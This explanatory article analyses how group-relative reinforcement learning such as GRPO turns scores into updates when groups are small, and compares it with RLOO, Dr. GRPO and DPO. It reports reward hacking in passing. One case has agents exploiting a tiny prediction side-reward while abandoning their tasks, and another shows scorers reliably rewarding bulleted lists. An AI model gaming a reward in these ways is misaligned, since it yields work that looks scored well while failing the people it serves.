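# What group-relative reinforcement learning rewards when groups are small

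## How group-relative training scores a response

Group-relative reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training large language models. The trainer gives the model a prompt, samples several responses and scores each one. It then adjusts the model so that responses scoring above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely. The best-known method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used a year later to train its reasoning model R1. *Olmo 3* (2025) and *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) each describe a family of open models trained with GRPO or an extension of it.

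### The policy-gradient update

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a *policy*, written π, which is a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. A checker, a second model or a judge gives each response a number, called the *reward* r(y). Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward, the average of r(y) over responses drawn from the policy.

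No trainer can list every possible response, so it has to estimate from samples which way to move the model's parameters. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in parameter space along which a quantity rises fastest. Then

∇ E[r(y)] = E[ r(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The identity holds because ∇π equals π times ∇ log π, which turns a sum over all responses into an average over sampled ones. The trainer samples a response and moves the parameters in the direction that most increases that response's log-probability, by an amount proportional to the reward. This estimator is called REINFORCE.

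The policy-gradient update without a baseline is correct on average but can be very noisy. Suppose a policy picks response A or response B with equal probability, A has a reward of 11 and B has a reward of 10, and the only parameter is the log-odds of A. Raising that parameter increases the log-probability of A at a rate of 0.5 and lowers that of B at the same rate. A sample of A therefore gives an update of 11 × 0.5 = 5.5, and a sample of B gives 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The average, +0.25, is the true gradient, but each update mostly reinforces whichever response was sampled. Subtracting 10.5 from both rewards removes this noise, because either sample then gives an update of exactly +0.25.

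The subtracted number is a *baseline*, and the result is the simplest form of *advantage*, the signed weight the update uses to make a sampled response more or less likely. A baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as it does not depend on the sampled response, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one and the gradient of a constant is zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the proof. The natural baseline is the policy's expected reward on the prompt. With this baseline, the update raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's average and lowers the probability of those that score below it.

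### From a value network to the group mean

The expected reward is unknown, so the trainer has to estimate it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual method before GRPO, trains a second network to do this. This value network, or critic, predicts the eventual reward from each point in an unfinished response and is typically about as large as the policy. PPO must load up to four models at once: the policy, the critic, a reward model and a reference model (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024, *Back to Basics*).

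The critic's task is also hard. *DeepSeekMath* points out that usually only the last token receives a reward, which leaves little to train on at earlier tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds that a long chain of reasoning may revise or contradict its opening, so a partial response is a poor guide to the final score.

GRPO drops the critic and samples more. For each prompt the trainer draws a *group* of G responses from the policy, and the mean of their rewards takes the place of the critic's prediction. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a measure of their spread:

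Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i and r stands for all G rewards in the group. Every token of response i gets the same advantage Aᵢ. The subtraction alone is called *centring*, and the subtraction and division together are called *normalisation*.

If one of four attempts at a mathematics problem is correct and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean reward is 0.25. The correct attempt deviates from the mean by 0.75, and each wrong attempt by −0.25. The squared deviations average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. The correct attempt's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong attempt's is −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, as they do in every group. (Software that divides the sum of the squared deviations by 3, one less than the group size, instead of 4 gets 1.5 and −0.5, which are in the same proportion.)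 If all four attempts had been wrong, every advantage would have been zero.

Two other parts of the method matter less here. Clipping, which GRPO takes from PPO, removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved a set distance from its value at sampling time. A separate term penalises the policy for drifting from a reference model. Many recipes with automatically checked answers now switch this term off, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

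The case for GRPO over PPO is mostly practical. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, on a mathematics benchmark, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one of its parameters at the usual setting, and came close after careful tuning. GRPO avoids that tuning and doesn't need memory for a critic. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) add a theoretical argument in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, where they prove that GRPO is asymptotically equivalent to an ideal method with access to the true value function. But that result describes the limit of large groups, and a group of four is far from it. If a policy solves a problem 25% of the time, the mean of four right-or-wrong rewards equals 0.25 in only 42% of groups. It is zero in 32% and at least 0.5 in the remaining 26%.

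### Two close relatives

The group mean includes the reward of the very response it is supposed to judge, and this breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the sampled response. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to language-model training from earlier work, avoids the problem by averaging only the other responses:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (G − 1)

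Counting a response in its own baseline is harmless. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the centred reward is exactly (G − 1)/G times the RLOO advantage. This follows from writing the group's total reward as the response's own reward plus G − 1 times the mean of the others. Every advantage is therefore multiplied by the same factor, one half in a group of two and seven eighths in a group of eight, and a larger learning rate makes up for it.

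The division by the standard deviation is another matter, because the divisor changes from group to group. Liu and colleagues argue that it biases training by giving some questions more weight than others, and they remove it. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), uses the centred reward alone:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r)

It also stops dividing each response's contribution by its length, a step in the original GRPO that penalised long wrong answers less per token than short ones. Applied to the group with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the three formulas give:

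| Method | Advantage | Correct response | Each wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | (rᵢ − mean) / std | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| RLOO | rᵢ − mean of the others | +1.00 | −0.33 |
| Dr. GRPO | rᵢ − mean | +0.75 | −0.25 |

Within one group, the advantages from GRPO and Dr. GRPO differ only in scale, but the scale factor varies between groups. GRPO's advantages are 2.31 times those of Dr. GRPO in this group and twice as large in a group with two correct and two wrong answers. Both methods are in current use. The training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, while most of the recipes described below name GRPO and don't mention removing the division.

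### Where the rewards come from

These formulas use two kinds of reward. One is for tasks with a checkable answer, where a program can compare the final answer with a reference or run the code against tests, and return 1 for success and 0 for failure. Researchers call this setting reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Because this reward takes few values, responses in a group often tie, and an elegant correct solution gets the same score as a clumsy one.

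When no program can check a response, such as a letter or a piece of advice, trainers use graded scores. These come from either a judge, which is a language model prompted to assess responses, or a reward model, which is a network that takes a response and outputs a number. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of responses in which a person or a judge has marked the better one, and the training loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding the same constant to all scores for a prompt would not change that loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. Subtracting the group mean removes any such constant, which fits the remark in *DeepSeekMath* that group-relative advantages suit the comparative nature of reward models. GRPO was first used with a reward model, though it later became known for training on checked answers.

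*DeepSeek-R1* describes a project that used both kinds. For mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek used only rules, because it had observed that neural reward models are prone to reward hacking, where the score rises but the quality does not. The rule-based reward for the first model, R1-Zero, added a score for accuracy to a score for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. When every answer in a group is wrong, only the formatting score can differ, so it alone determines the advantages.

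DeepSeek trained a reward model for general helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses. It used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare each pair four times with the order of the responses randomised, then averaged the results and kept only pairs with a clear gap. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

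### How large the groups are

In the first GRPO run, *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 responses per question. *DeepSeek-R1* drew 16 for each of 32 questions per step, and most recipes since have used 16 or fewer. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), the report on an NVIDIA model that handles images, video and audio as well as text, uses 16 responses per prompt with a variant of GRPO. So does *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a study that trains a safety classifier.

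Groups of eight are at least as common. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) uses them with 256 prompts per step, as does the main configuration in *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026). *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open mathematics and search model, reports one setting with 24 problems and 16 responses each, and another with 384 problems and 8 responses each. Some academic experiments use groups of four. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) reports runs on a single graphics processor with four prompts per step and four responses to each, and Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, drew four responses per prompt to train a model that predicts the results of biological experiments.

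These are published recipes, and they provide little evidence of what the leading closed laboratories do. Their group sizes seem to reflect habit as much as calculation. Bay and Yearick write that trainers often fix the size at 8 or 16 by convention.

The time and energy needed to generate responses keep groups small. With B prompts per step and G responses to each, the policy must generate B × G responses before each update, then a new set afterward because the policy has changed. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) collect measurements in which generation takes roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90% of the time per training step. In their own tests, on shorter responses, it took 49% and 58%. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) reports that generation took 72.9% of the time in one GRPO run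 on mathematics, while training the policy took 12.7%. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), an energy audit of the Olmo 3 models, finds that generation dominates both the time and the energy used in the reinforcement learning stage.

A larger group also means a longer wait, because in the simplest set-up the update cannot start until the slowest response has finished. The time saved by using a smaller group depends on the task. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* replaced eight responses per prompt with one response and an extra scoring pass, which made total training 1.2 to 2.3 times faster. The comparison held prompts and steps equal, but not accuracy.

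Longer reasoning has also increased the compute needed for each response. *DeepSeekMath* capped responses at 1,024 tokens, so a group of 64 could use at most 65,536 tokens. R1-Zero's cap began at 32,768, which allows a group of 16 to use up to 524,288 tokens, eight times as many for a quarter of the responses. *ZGCM-1* allows up to 65,536 new tokens per response, so a group of eight can reach the same total. For a fixed number of responses per step, doubling the group size halves the number of different prompts in each step.

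Under GRPO, the advantage of a response depends on the few other responses the policy produced alongside it. In a group of four, a correct answer gets +1.73 if the other three are wrong, +1 if one of them is also correct, +0.58 if two are, and 0 if all three are. In a group of two with unequal rewards, the higher-scoring response gets +1 and the lower gets −1, regardless of the gap between them. Training adds up these advantages across many groups.

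## What normalisation keeps from the scores and what it discards

Normalisation removes both the level and the scale of a group's rewards, so adding 10 to every reward or multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the advantages unchanged. A group that scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 gets the same advantages as a group that scores 5, 5, 5 and 95. Normalisation keeps only the order of the scores and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, which carry very little information when the group is small.

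### Two responses leave only the sign

Suppose the two rewards in a group are a and b, where a is larger than b by d. The mean lies halfway between them, so the deviations are +d/2 and −d/2. Both have size d/2, so the standard deviation is also d/2. Dividing each deviation by it gives +1 and −1, regardless of the size of the gap. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) write this result as Aᵢ = sign(rᵢ − rⱼ) in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*

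If the software divides the sum of squared deviations by G − 1, two scores that differ by d have a standard deviation of d/√2. Their advantages are then +0.71 and −0.71, again the same for every gap.

When the scores tie, normalisation divides zero by zero. Vojnovic and Yun define the advantage as zero in that case, and software gets the same result by adding a tiny constant to the divisor. The constant also shrinks the advantages from ±1 when the scores are very close, but only slightly. With a constant of 0.000001, a gap of 0.001 still produces advantages of ±0.998.

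A group of two thus reduces numerical scores to a pairwise judgement of which response is better, discarding how much better it is. If a judge scores two letters 9.1 and 9.0 out of 10, the update favours the first over the second as strongly as if the scores had been 9 and 1.

### What a larger group adds

The G advantages in a mixed group always sum to zero, and their squares always sum to G. These two constraints leave G − 2 numbers free to vary, which is fourteen in a group of sixteen. A group of two has none, so normalisation keeps only the order of the two scores.

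In a group of three, the single number is the position of the middle reward, t, on a scale where the lowest reward is 0 and the highest is 1. Rewards of 2, 3 and 4 give t = 0.5, and so do rewards of 10, 50 and 90.

| Rewards | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | −0.71 | −0.71 | +1.41 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | −1.22 | 0 | +1.22 |
| 0, 1, 1 | −1.41 | +0.71 | +0.71 |

A third response adds information about whether the middle score is nearer the top or the bottom, but not about how far apart the top and bottom are. With right-or-wrong rewards, the number of correct responses in the group determines every advantage.

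The same two equations limit how large an advantage can be. Suppose one response has advantage A. The other G − 1 advantages must sum to −A, and their squares add up to the least when they are all equal, which makes that total A²/(G − 1). All the squares together come to G, so A² + A²/(G − 1) can't exceed G. Rearranging gives

|A| ≤ √(G − 1)

Statisticians know this bound as Samuelson's inequality. A response reaches it when all the others tie.

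| Group size | Largest possible advantage | If the software divides by G − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 2.65 | 2.47 |
| 16 | 3.87 | 3.75 |
| 64 | 7.94 | 7.88 |

If one of four responses scores 1,000 and the rest score 0, the high-scoring response gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it had scored 1. The maximum advantage is higher in larger groups, but the update also averages over more responses, so a single high-scoring response contributes a smaller share of it. Its advantage divided by the group size is 0.50 in a pair, 0.33 in a group of eight and 0.12 in a group of 64.

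Losing the size of the gaps between scores does harm only if the sizes meant something. They do when the reward is the fraction of tests that a program passes. The gaps between a reward model's scores are more doubtful, because developers train such models on comparisons. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *GOPO* that the order of these scores is more reliable than the distances between them, so their method deliberately keeps only the order. It gives the best response in a group +2, the worst −2, and the others evenly spaced values in between according to rank.

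Choi and colleagues compared the rank-based rule with GRPO on summarisation and chat, using three sizes of the open model Qwen3 and eight responses per prompt. The rank-based runs reached higher rewards throughout training, and a language-model judge preferred their outputs at most checkpoints. With the 8-billion-parameter model on summarisation, the rank-based policy matched GRPO's final validation reward by step 100, and the judge preferred it to the final GRPO policy 52% of the time. Some of this speed may come from larger steps, since the average squared advantage in a group of eight is 1.71 under the rank rule and 1 under GRPO, and the rank-based policy moved away from its reference model faster. In a group of two, the methods differ only by a factor of 2, because GRPO already keeps only the order of the scores.

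### Tiny differences at full strength

Removing the scale also lets a trivial difference produce a full-sized update. Suppose four attempts at a task all fail, and a minor side reward gives them 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same as if the side reward were a thousand times larger. Giving the side reward a small coefficient limits its influence only when the main reward varies within the group.

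*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from agents trained to do household tasks in a text-based simulator, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step the agents also predicted features of their next observation, and they received a small extra reward whenever their prediction score improved on the previous step. This reward had a coefficient of 0.1, so it could change an episode's total by at most 0.1. But when every episode in a group failed, only the extra reward differed between episodes, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancelled the coefficient. The agents learned to predict almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks.

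Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The advantages reached about ±7 to ±9 in all three runs, and the final success rates were 0% or 1%. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought success back to the level of runs without the prediction reward.

Advantages of that size exceed 1.5, this software's ceiling for a group of four values, because the software treated every step of every episode as a separate member of the group. Four episodes of up to 50 steps make a pool of up to 200 values, which raises the ceiling to about 14. The "group size" in a recipe can therefore differ from the number of values the software normalises.

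Amplification alone did not cause the collapse. Every run also had a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, which the division amplified in the same way, and the runs with only that penalty did not collapse. Wang concludes that a collapse also requires the amplified reward to keep varying within groups and to be open to gaming. A larger group is less likely to consist entirely of failures, but when it does, the division still amplifies the side reward. The collapse occurred at every group size Wang tried.

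### The update as an average over pairs

Group-relative training compares responses in pairs even when the group is large. To see this, take centring alone and write gᵢ for ∇ log π(yᵢ | x), the direction in parameter space that makes response i more likely. The group's update is the average of (rᵢ − mean) gᵢ. A response's distance from the mean is the average of its distances from all G responses, so

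update = (1/G²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (rᵢ − rⱼ) gᵢ

The labels i and j are interchangeable, so the update also equals (1/G²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (rⱼ − rᵢ) gⱼ. Averaging the two expressions gives

update = (1/2G²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (rᵢ − rⱼ)(gᵢ − gⱼ)

This sum counts each of the G(G − 1)/2 pairs twice. The update is therefore (G − 1)/(2G) times the average, over all pairs, of the reward difference multiplied by the difference of log-probability gradients. Zhou and colleagues prove the same identity for the leave-one-out baseline, where the constant factor is 1/2.

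Each pair of answers in a group pushes the policy towards the higher-scoring answer and away from the other, in proportion to the difference between their scores. A group of four contains six pairs and a group of eight contains 28. If only one of four answers is correct, the three pairs that include it contribute to the update, while the three pairs of wrong answers contribute nothing because their scores are equal.

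Statisticians call an average of this kind, taken over all pairs in a sample, a *U-statistic*, where the U stands for "unbiased". The estimate from a single pair equals the true gradient of the expected reward on average, so the average over all pairs does too, at any sample size. With centring alone, and once the learning rate has absorbed the constant, a group of two and a group of 64 estimate the same gradient and differ only in noise.

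In the earlier example, responses A and B were equally likely, with rewards of 11 and 10, and the true gradient was 0.25. With the leave-one-out baseline, a pair gives 0.5 when it contains one A and one B, and 0 when both responses are the same. These estimates are correct on average, but no single pair gives the true gradient. The standard deviation of the update falls from 0.25 in groups of two to 0.10 in groups of four and less than 0.01 in groups of 64.

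The pairs in a group overlap, so 28 pairs from eight responses usually carry less information than 28 pairs that share no responses. Zhou and colleagues use the standard Hoeffding decomposition to split the noise into two parts. The first would remain even if the trainer knew the policy's expected reward exactly, and its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/G. The second comes from estimating that expected reward from the group, and its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/G², so it matters mainly in small groups. In the example with A and B, all of the noise is of the second kind.

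Dividing by the standard deviation changes the picture. As Vojnovic and Yun point out, the standard deviation can itself be written in terms of pairs, and GRPO's update becomes

update = Σ (rᵢ − rⱼ)(gᵢ − gⱼ) / (G · √Σ (rᵢ − rⱼ)²)

with both sums running over the distinct pairs. The weight of each pair now depends on all the other gaps in the group. A pair that scores 0 and 1 counts fully on its own, but for much less if a third response scores 10.

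Normalisation also makes the objective depend on the group size. Vojnovic and Yun show that with two responses per group, GRPO raises the probability that a response scores higher than one drawn from the policy that generated the group, minus the probability that it scores lower. As the group grows, the objective approaches the expected reward divided by the standard deviation of the policy's rewards. With graded scores, changing the group size can therefore change which responses GRPO favours.

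### Is GRPO secretly DPO?

*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) draws a stronger conclusion from the pairwise view, summed up in its subtitle, "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO". Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy directly on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the preferred one, without a separate reward model. The paper's argument covers right-or-wrong rewards.

1. A training loss is *contrastive* if its gradient raises the probability of good examples and lowers that of bad ones. The definition leaves the weights on the examples open.
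2. DPO fits this definition, with one good and one bad response in each comparison.
3. GRPO fits it too. If a share p̂ of the group is correct, the update equals √(p̂(1 − p̂)) times the average gradient of the correct responses minus the average gradient of the wrong ones.
4. Drawing more responses of either kind only gives a better estimate of those two averages.
5. GRPO is thus doing preference optimisation on fresh samples. It works because of the contrast between correct and wrong responses and does not need an accurate estimate of the expected reward, so two responses are enough.

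The third step is easy to check with a group of four answers, one of which is correct. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and makes up a quarter of the group, and multiplying the two gives 0.43. The wrong answers have advantages of magnitude 0.58 and make up three quarters of the group, which also gives 0.43. Both products equal √(0.25 × 0.75).

Wu and colleagues also suggest why the contrast would reduce noise. The same model writes both responses to the same prompt, so their gradients should have much in common, and subtracting one from the other removes the common part. But if both are equally noisy, their difference is less noisy than the correct response's gradient alone only when the correlation between the two gradients exceeds one half.

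For a pair with one better and one worse response, GRPO and DPO both move the policy along g⁺ − g⁻, the gradient of the better response minus that of the worse. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* and use it to argue for DPO as a way to train agents with fewer resources. But a loss needs little more than this direction to count as contrastive, and the two methods differ in other ways that affect training.

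The weight on a pair is one of them. Let m be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, compared with the reference model. DPO's loss for the pair is −log σ(βm), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) and β is a constant that the trainer chooses. Its update is

β · σ(−βm) · (g⁺ − g⁻)

The factor σ(−βm) starts at 0.5 and falls as the pair separates. It is 0.12 when βm reaches 2 and below 0.01 when it reaches 5, so DPO barely updates on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin. GRPO with two responses gives every new mixed pair the same ±1, however unlikely the worse response has become. Its signal fades because a policy that rarely fails produces few mixed pairs.

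The two methods also get their pairs from different sources. Standard DPO uses a dataset that people labelled before training, while GRPO draws new responses from the current policy at every step. The DPO loss doesn't require a pre-labelled dataset, however. Truong and colleagues apply a DPO-style loss to the best and worst of several new attempts at each task.

DPO's loss assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability of preferring one response to another is σ of the difference between their underlying rewards. GRPO accepts any numerical scores and assumes nothing about how they arose. In *Follow the Winners*, De Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026) derive both methods within one framework and find that they need different assumptions about how the trainer observes preferences. In that analysis, GRPO's group-mean advantage is risk-neutral, valuing an uncertain outcome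 at its average, while DPO is risk-seeking to a limited degree.

Vojnovic and Yun suggest that GRPO with groups of two more closely resembles Nash Learning from Human Feedback, which trains a policy to win comparisons against an opponent policy. The quantity GRPO maximises then matches the reward part of that method's objective, up to constants. Both use fresh samples and win probabilities, and neither has a weight that fades as a pair separates.

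In GRPO, group size affects how much hard prompts count relative to easier ones, as well as the variance of the update. *It Takes Two* argues that it affects only the variance, which is the paper's most important claim for practice. The pairwise identity supports that claim for centring alone, but another result in the paper points to an exception when GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. Let p be the policy's chance of answering a prompt correctly. In a group of two, a correct response gets +1 if its partner is wrong and 0 otherwise, which averages 1 − p, and a wrong response averages −p. In a very large group, both values are larger by a factor of 1/√(p(1 − p)). That factor is 2 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time and about 10 for one that it solves 1% of the time, so the larger group gives the harder prompt more relative weight. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the factor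 and call it a design choice whose value is still an open question. A later section tests the claim about variance against training runs with groups of different sizes.

### Rewarding the least bad response

A group-relative advantage contains no information about whether any response was good. Two letters that score 2 and 1 out of 10 get advantages of +1 and −1, as do two that score 10 and 9. If all the responses are bad, the update makes the least bad one more likely.

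With right-or-wrong rewards, a wrong answer can never score above the group's average, so its advantage is negative, or zero if every answer in the group is wrong. However, *Learning from Failures* (2026) points out that all the wrong answers in a mixed group get the same negative advantage, including any that were nearly right. Partial credit would distinguish nearly right answers from hopeless ones, but it would also allow a wrong answer to score above average.

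Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, measured how often failed responses get a positive advantage. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to check solutions to coding and mathematics problems. The model rated one correct and one incorrect solution. The reward was 1 or 0.5 for rating the correct one higher, and −1 or −2 for a tie or the wrong order, depending on the size of the mistake. In a representative batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of the responses were failures with a positive advantage.

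In one of their examples, a response preferred the wrong solution and received −1. The group mean was −1.125, so the response's advantage before division was +0.125. A group of eight has this mean if, for instance, seven responses score −1 and one scores −2. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would then give each of the seven +0.38 and the last one −2.65.

A larger group doesn't always help. Suppose a correct response scores 1, and failures are evenly split between mild ones that score −1 and severe ones that score −2. The table shows how often a mild failure gets a positive advantage.

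| Policy's success rate | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| 10% | 45% | 64% | 72% | 100% |

At a success rate of 50%, the policy's expected reward is −0.25. A mild failure earns less than that, and the update reinforces it only when a small group happens to contain too few successes. This stops happening in larger groups, and even in pairs the average advantage of a mild failure is negative. At a success rate of 10%, the expected reward is −1.25, so a mild failure is better than the policy's average. Larger groups reinforce it more often, although its average advantage falls slightly, from +0.35 in pairs to +0.28 as the group size goes to infinity.

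It is debatable whether the second case is a fault. Replacing severe failures with mild ones raises the expected reward, as the policy gradient is meant to do, and partial credit exists to guide a weak policy towards success. The objection is stronger when a higher score among failures doesn't mean the response is closer to correct. Garg and colleagues limit their argument to tasks where correctness is objective but the scores are poorly calibrated. A judge that gives marks for confident prose would produce such scores.

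Their remedy, Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), sets a minimum for the baseline:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − max(threshold, mean(r))

The threshold is the lowest reward that counts as correct, which was 0 in these experiments. A failed response can therefore never get a positive advantage, and the response in the example gets −1 instead of +0.125. Once the group mean rises above the threshold, the formula is the same as ordinary centring, so a correct response gets a positive advantage only if its reward is above the group mean. The share of responses with the group mean as their baseline rose from about 30% early in training to about 80% by the end.

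CoRPO was more accurate than GRPO on the domain outside its training but less accurate on the domain it was trained on. After training on coding, CoRPO averaged 61.7% on mathematics and GRPO 60.2%, while on coding CoRPO averaged 65.5% and GRPO 67.1%. After training on mathematics, CoRPO was 0.2 points above GRPO on coding and 1.5 points below it on mathematics. These runs used groups of eight. In a further run with groups of four, CoRPO overtook GRPO on the domain outside its training within 100 steps.

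A threshold also changes less than it seems to, because a constant baseline leaves the average update unchanged. On a prompt where nearly every group falls below the threshold, CoRPO and plain centring therefore push the policy in the same average direction. Severe failures get −2 and mild ones −1, but because probabilities must sum to one, pushing hard against the severe failures still makes the mild ones more likely. Any difference in results must come from something else, such as noise, clipping or groups that straddle the threshold. Garg and colleagues attribute CoRPO's better transfer to more cautious updates.

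Some evidence suggests that such side effects matter. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group mean with a fixed threshold for right-or-wrong rewards, so that all-wrong groups get negative advantages and all-correct groups get positive ones. In groups of eight, this method reached 85.8% accuracy over five runs, compared with 81.7% over seven runs for Dr. GRPO, which had done worse in smaller groups. The paper attributes the gain to learning from groups that would otherwise provide no learning signal, and finds that the expected size of the gradient does not explain it.

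DPO-style training has the same problem when it uses extreme pairs. Truong and colleagues score each attempt by its correctness, minus small deductions for tool calls and length, and train on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring attempts. By that formula, if every attempt fails, the preferred one is a failure that used few tools and steps.

Because normalisation discards the absolute level of the scores, it can also penalise correct responses. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that when the reward adds other scores to correctness, a correct response can get a negative advantage. Suppose correctness is worth 1 point and style up to 1 more, and that in a group of four, two correct, well-written answers score 1.9 each, a correct but clumsy one scores 1.1 and a wrong one scores 0.2. The mean is 1.275, so the update makes the clumsy correct answer less likely. CoRPO's threshold does not prevent this, because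 the group mean is already above it.

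## How often the higher score marks the better response

In a group of two, normalisation keeps only which response scored higher, so the update helps only if the higher score usually belongs to the better response. Scores contain errors. A judge may score a letter at 7 on one reading and 8 on the next, and a reward model may overrate one response and underrate another. Such errors reverse the order of a pair more often when they are large or when the two responses are close in quality.

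### A reward as quality plus noise

We model a response's reward as its quality plus an error, r = q + ε. We assume that the errors on different responses are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation τ. A later section covers errors that a whole group shares, which behave differently.

This model is nearly a century old. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, applied it to people comparing handwriting specimens, weights or shades of grey. An observer who compares the same two specimens several times doesn't always prefer the same one. Thurstone concluded that the observer's impression of each specimen fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression on that occasion. The law relates the typical values to the share of judgements that favour the first specimen:

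S₁ − S₂ = x · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the typical values, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two impressions, and ρ is the correlation between their fluctuations. x is the share of judgements converted into standard deviations of the normal curve, so 50% gives x = 0 and 84% gives x = 1. A generous mood raises both impressions together, which makes ρ positive, and its effect partly cancels out in the comparison. In the simplest case, both standard deviations equal σ and ρ is zero, so the square root is σ√2, which Thurstone writes as 1.4142 in units of σ.

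Applied to rewards, with a quality gap of Δ between two responses, the simplest case gives

P(better response scores higher) = Φ(Δ / (τ√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The √2 appears because both scores contain errors, so the variance of their difference is 2τ². In a group of two, the better response gets +1 with this probability and −1 otherwise. Its expected advantage is therefore Φ − (1 − Φ), or

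2Φ(Δ / (τ√2)) − 1

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, uses a slightly different curve. As Agresti (1992) writes it, each item has one parameter, and the log-odds that one item beats another equal the difference between their parameters. The probability of winning is the logistic function σ of that difference, as DPO's loss also assumes. Bradley's later survey, *Paired Comparisons*, lists food technology, marketing research and sport among the main uses.

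Developers usually train reward models with a loss based on the Bradley–Terry model, so the gap between two scores corresponds to a predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred. A gap of 0.1 corresponds to 52.5%, and a gap of 5 to 99.3%. In a group of two, GRPO gives the responses advantages of +1 and −1 in both cases.

A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, but its errors still act like noise when they vary haphazardly from one response to the next, because the policy rarely produces the same response twice. If the reward model instead consistently overscores responses with a recognisable feature, such as bulleted lists, the policy can learn to produce that kind of response.

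### Reliable differences outweigh large ones

In a hypothetical example, a scorer rates two answers to each of two prompts. On the first prompt, one answer gives better advice by 0.1, but the scorer's errors in rating advice are large, with a standard deviation of 0.3. On the second, the two answers are equally good, but one contains a bulleted list. The scorer adds 0.02 for lists, and its other errors on this prompt have a standard deviation of only 0.01.

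| | Gap | Noise (τ) | Pairs in which the favoured response loses | Expected advantage, GRPO | Expected advantage, centring only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better advice | 0.10 | 0.30 | 41% | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Bulleted list | 0.02 | 0.01 | 8% | 0.84 | 0.01 |

With centring alone, the better advice gets five times as strong a push as the list, but under GRPO the list's push is 4.5 times as strong. Small groups thus reward differences that the scorer detects reliably, whether or not they are large. The choice of model hardly matters, since Bradley–Terry, with the same spread in the difference between scores, gives expected advantages of 0.21 for the better advice and 0.86 for the list.

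The reversal requires different amounts of noise on the two prompts, because with equal noise the larger gap would get the larger expected advantage. Surface features are often easier to score consistently than the soundness of advice. The quirk matters most when the responses are otherwise alike, since any other variation between them also acts as noise. If the answers to the second prompt also varied randomly in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the list's expected advantage would fall to 0.04.

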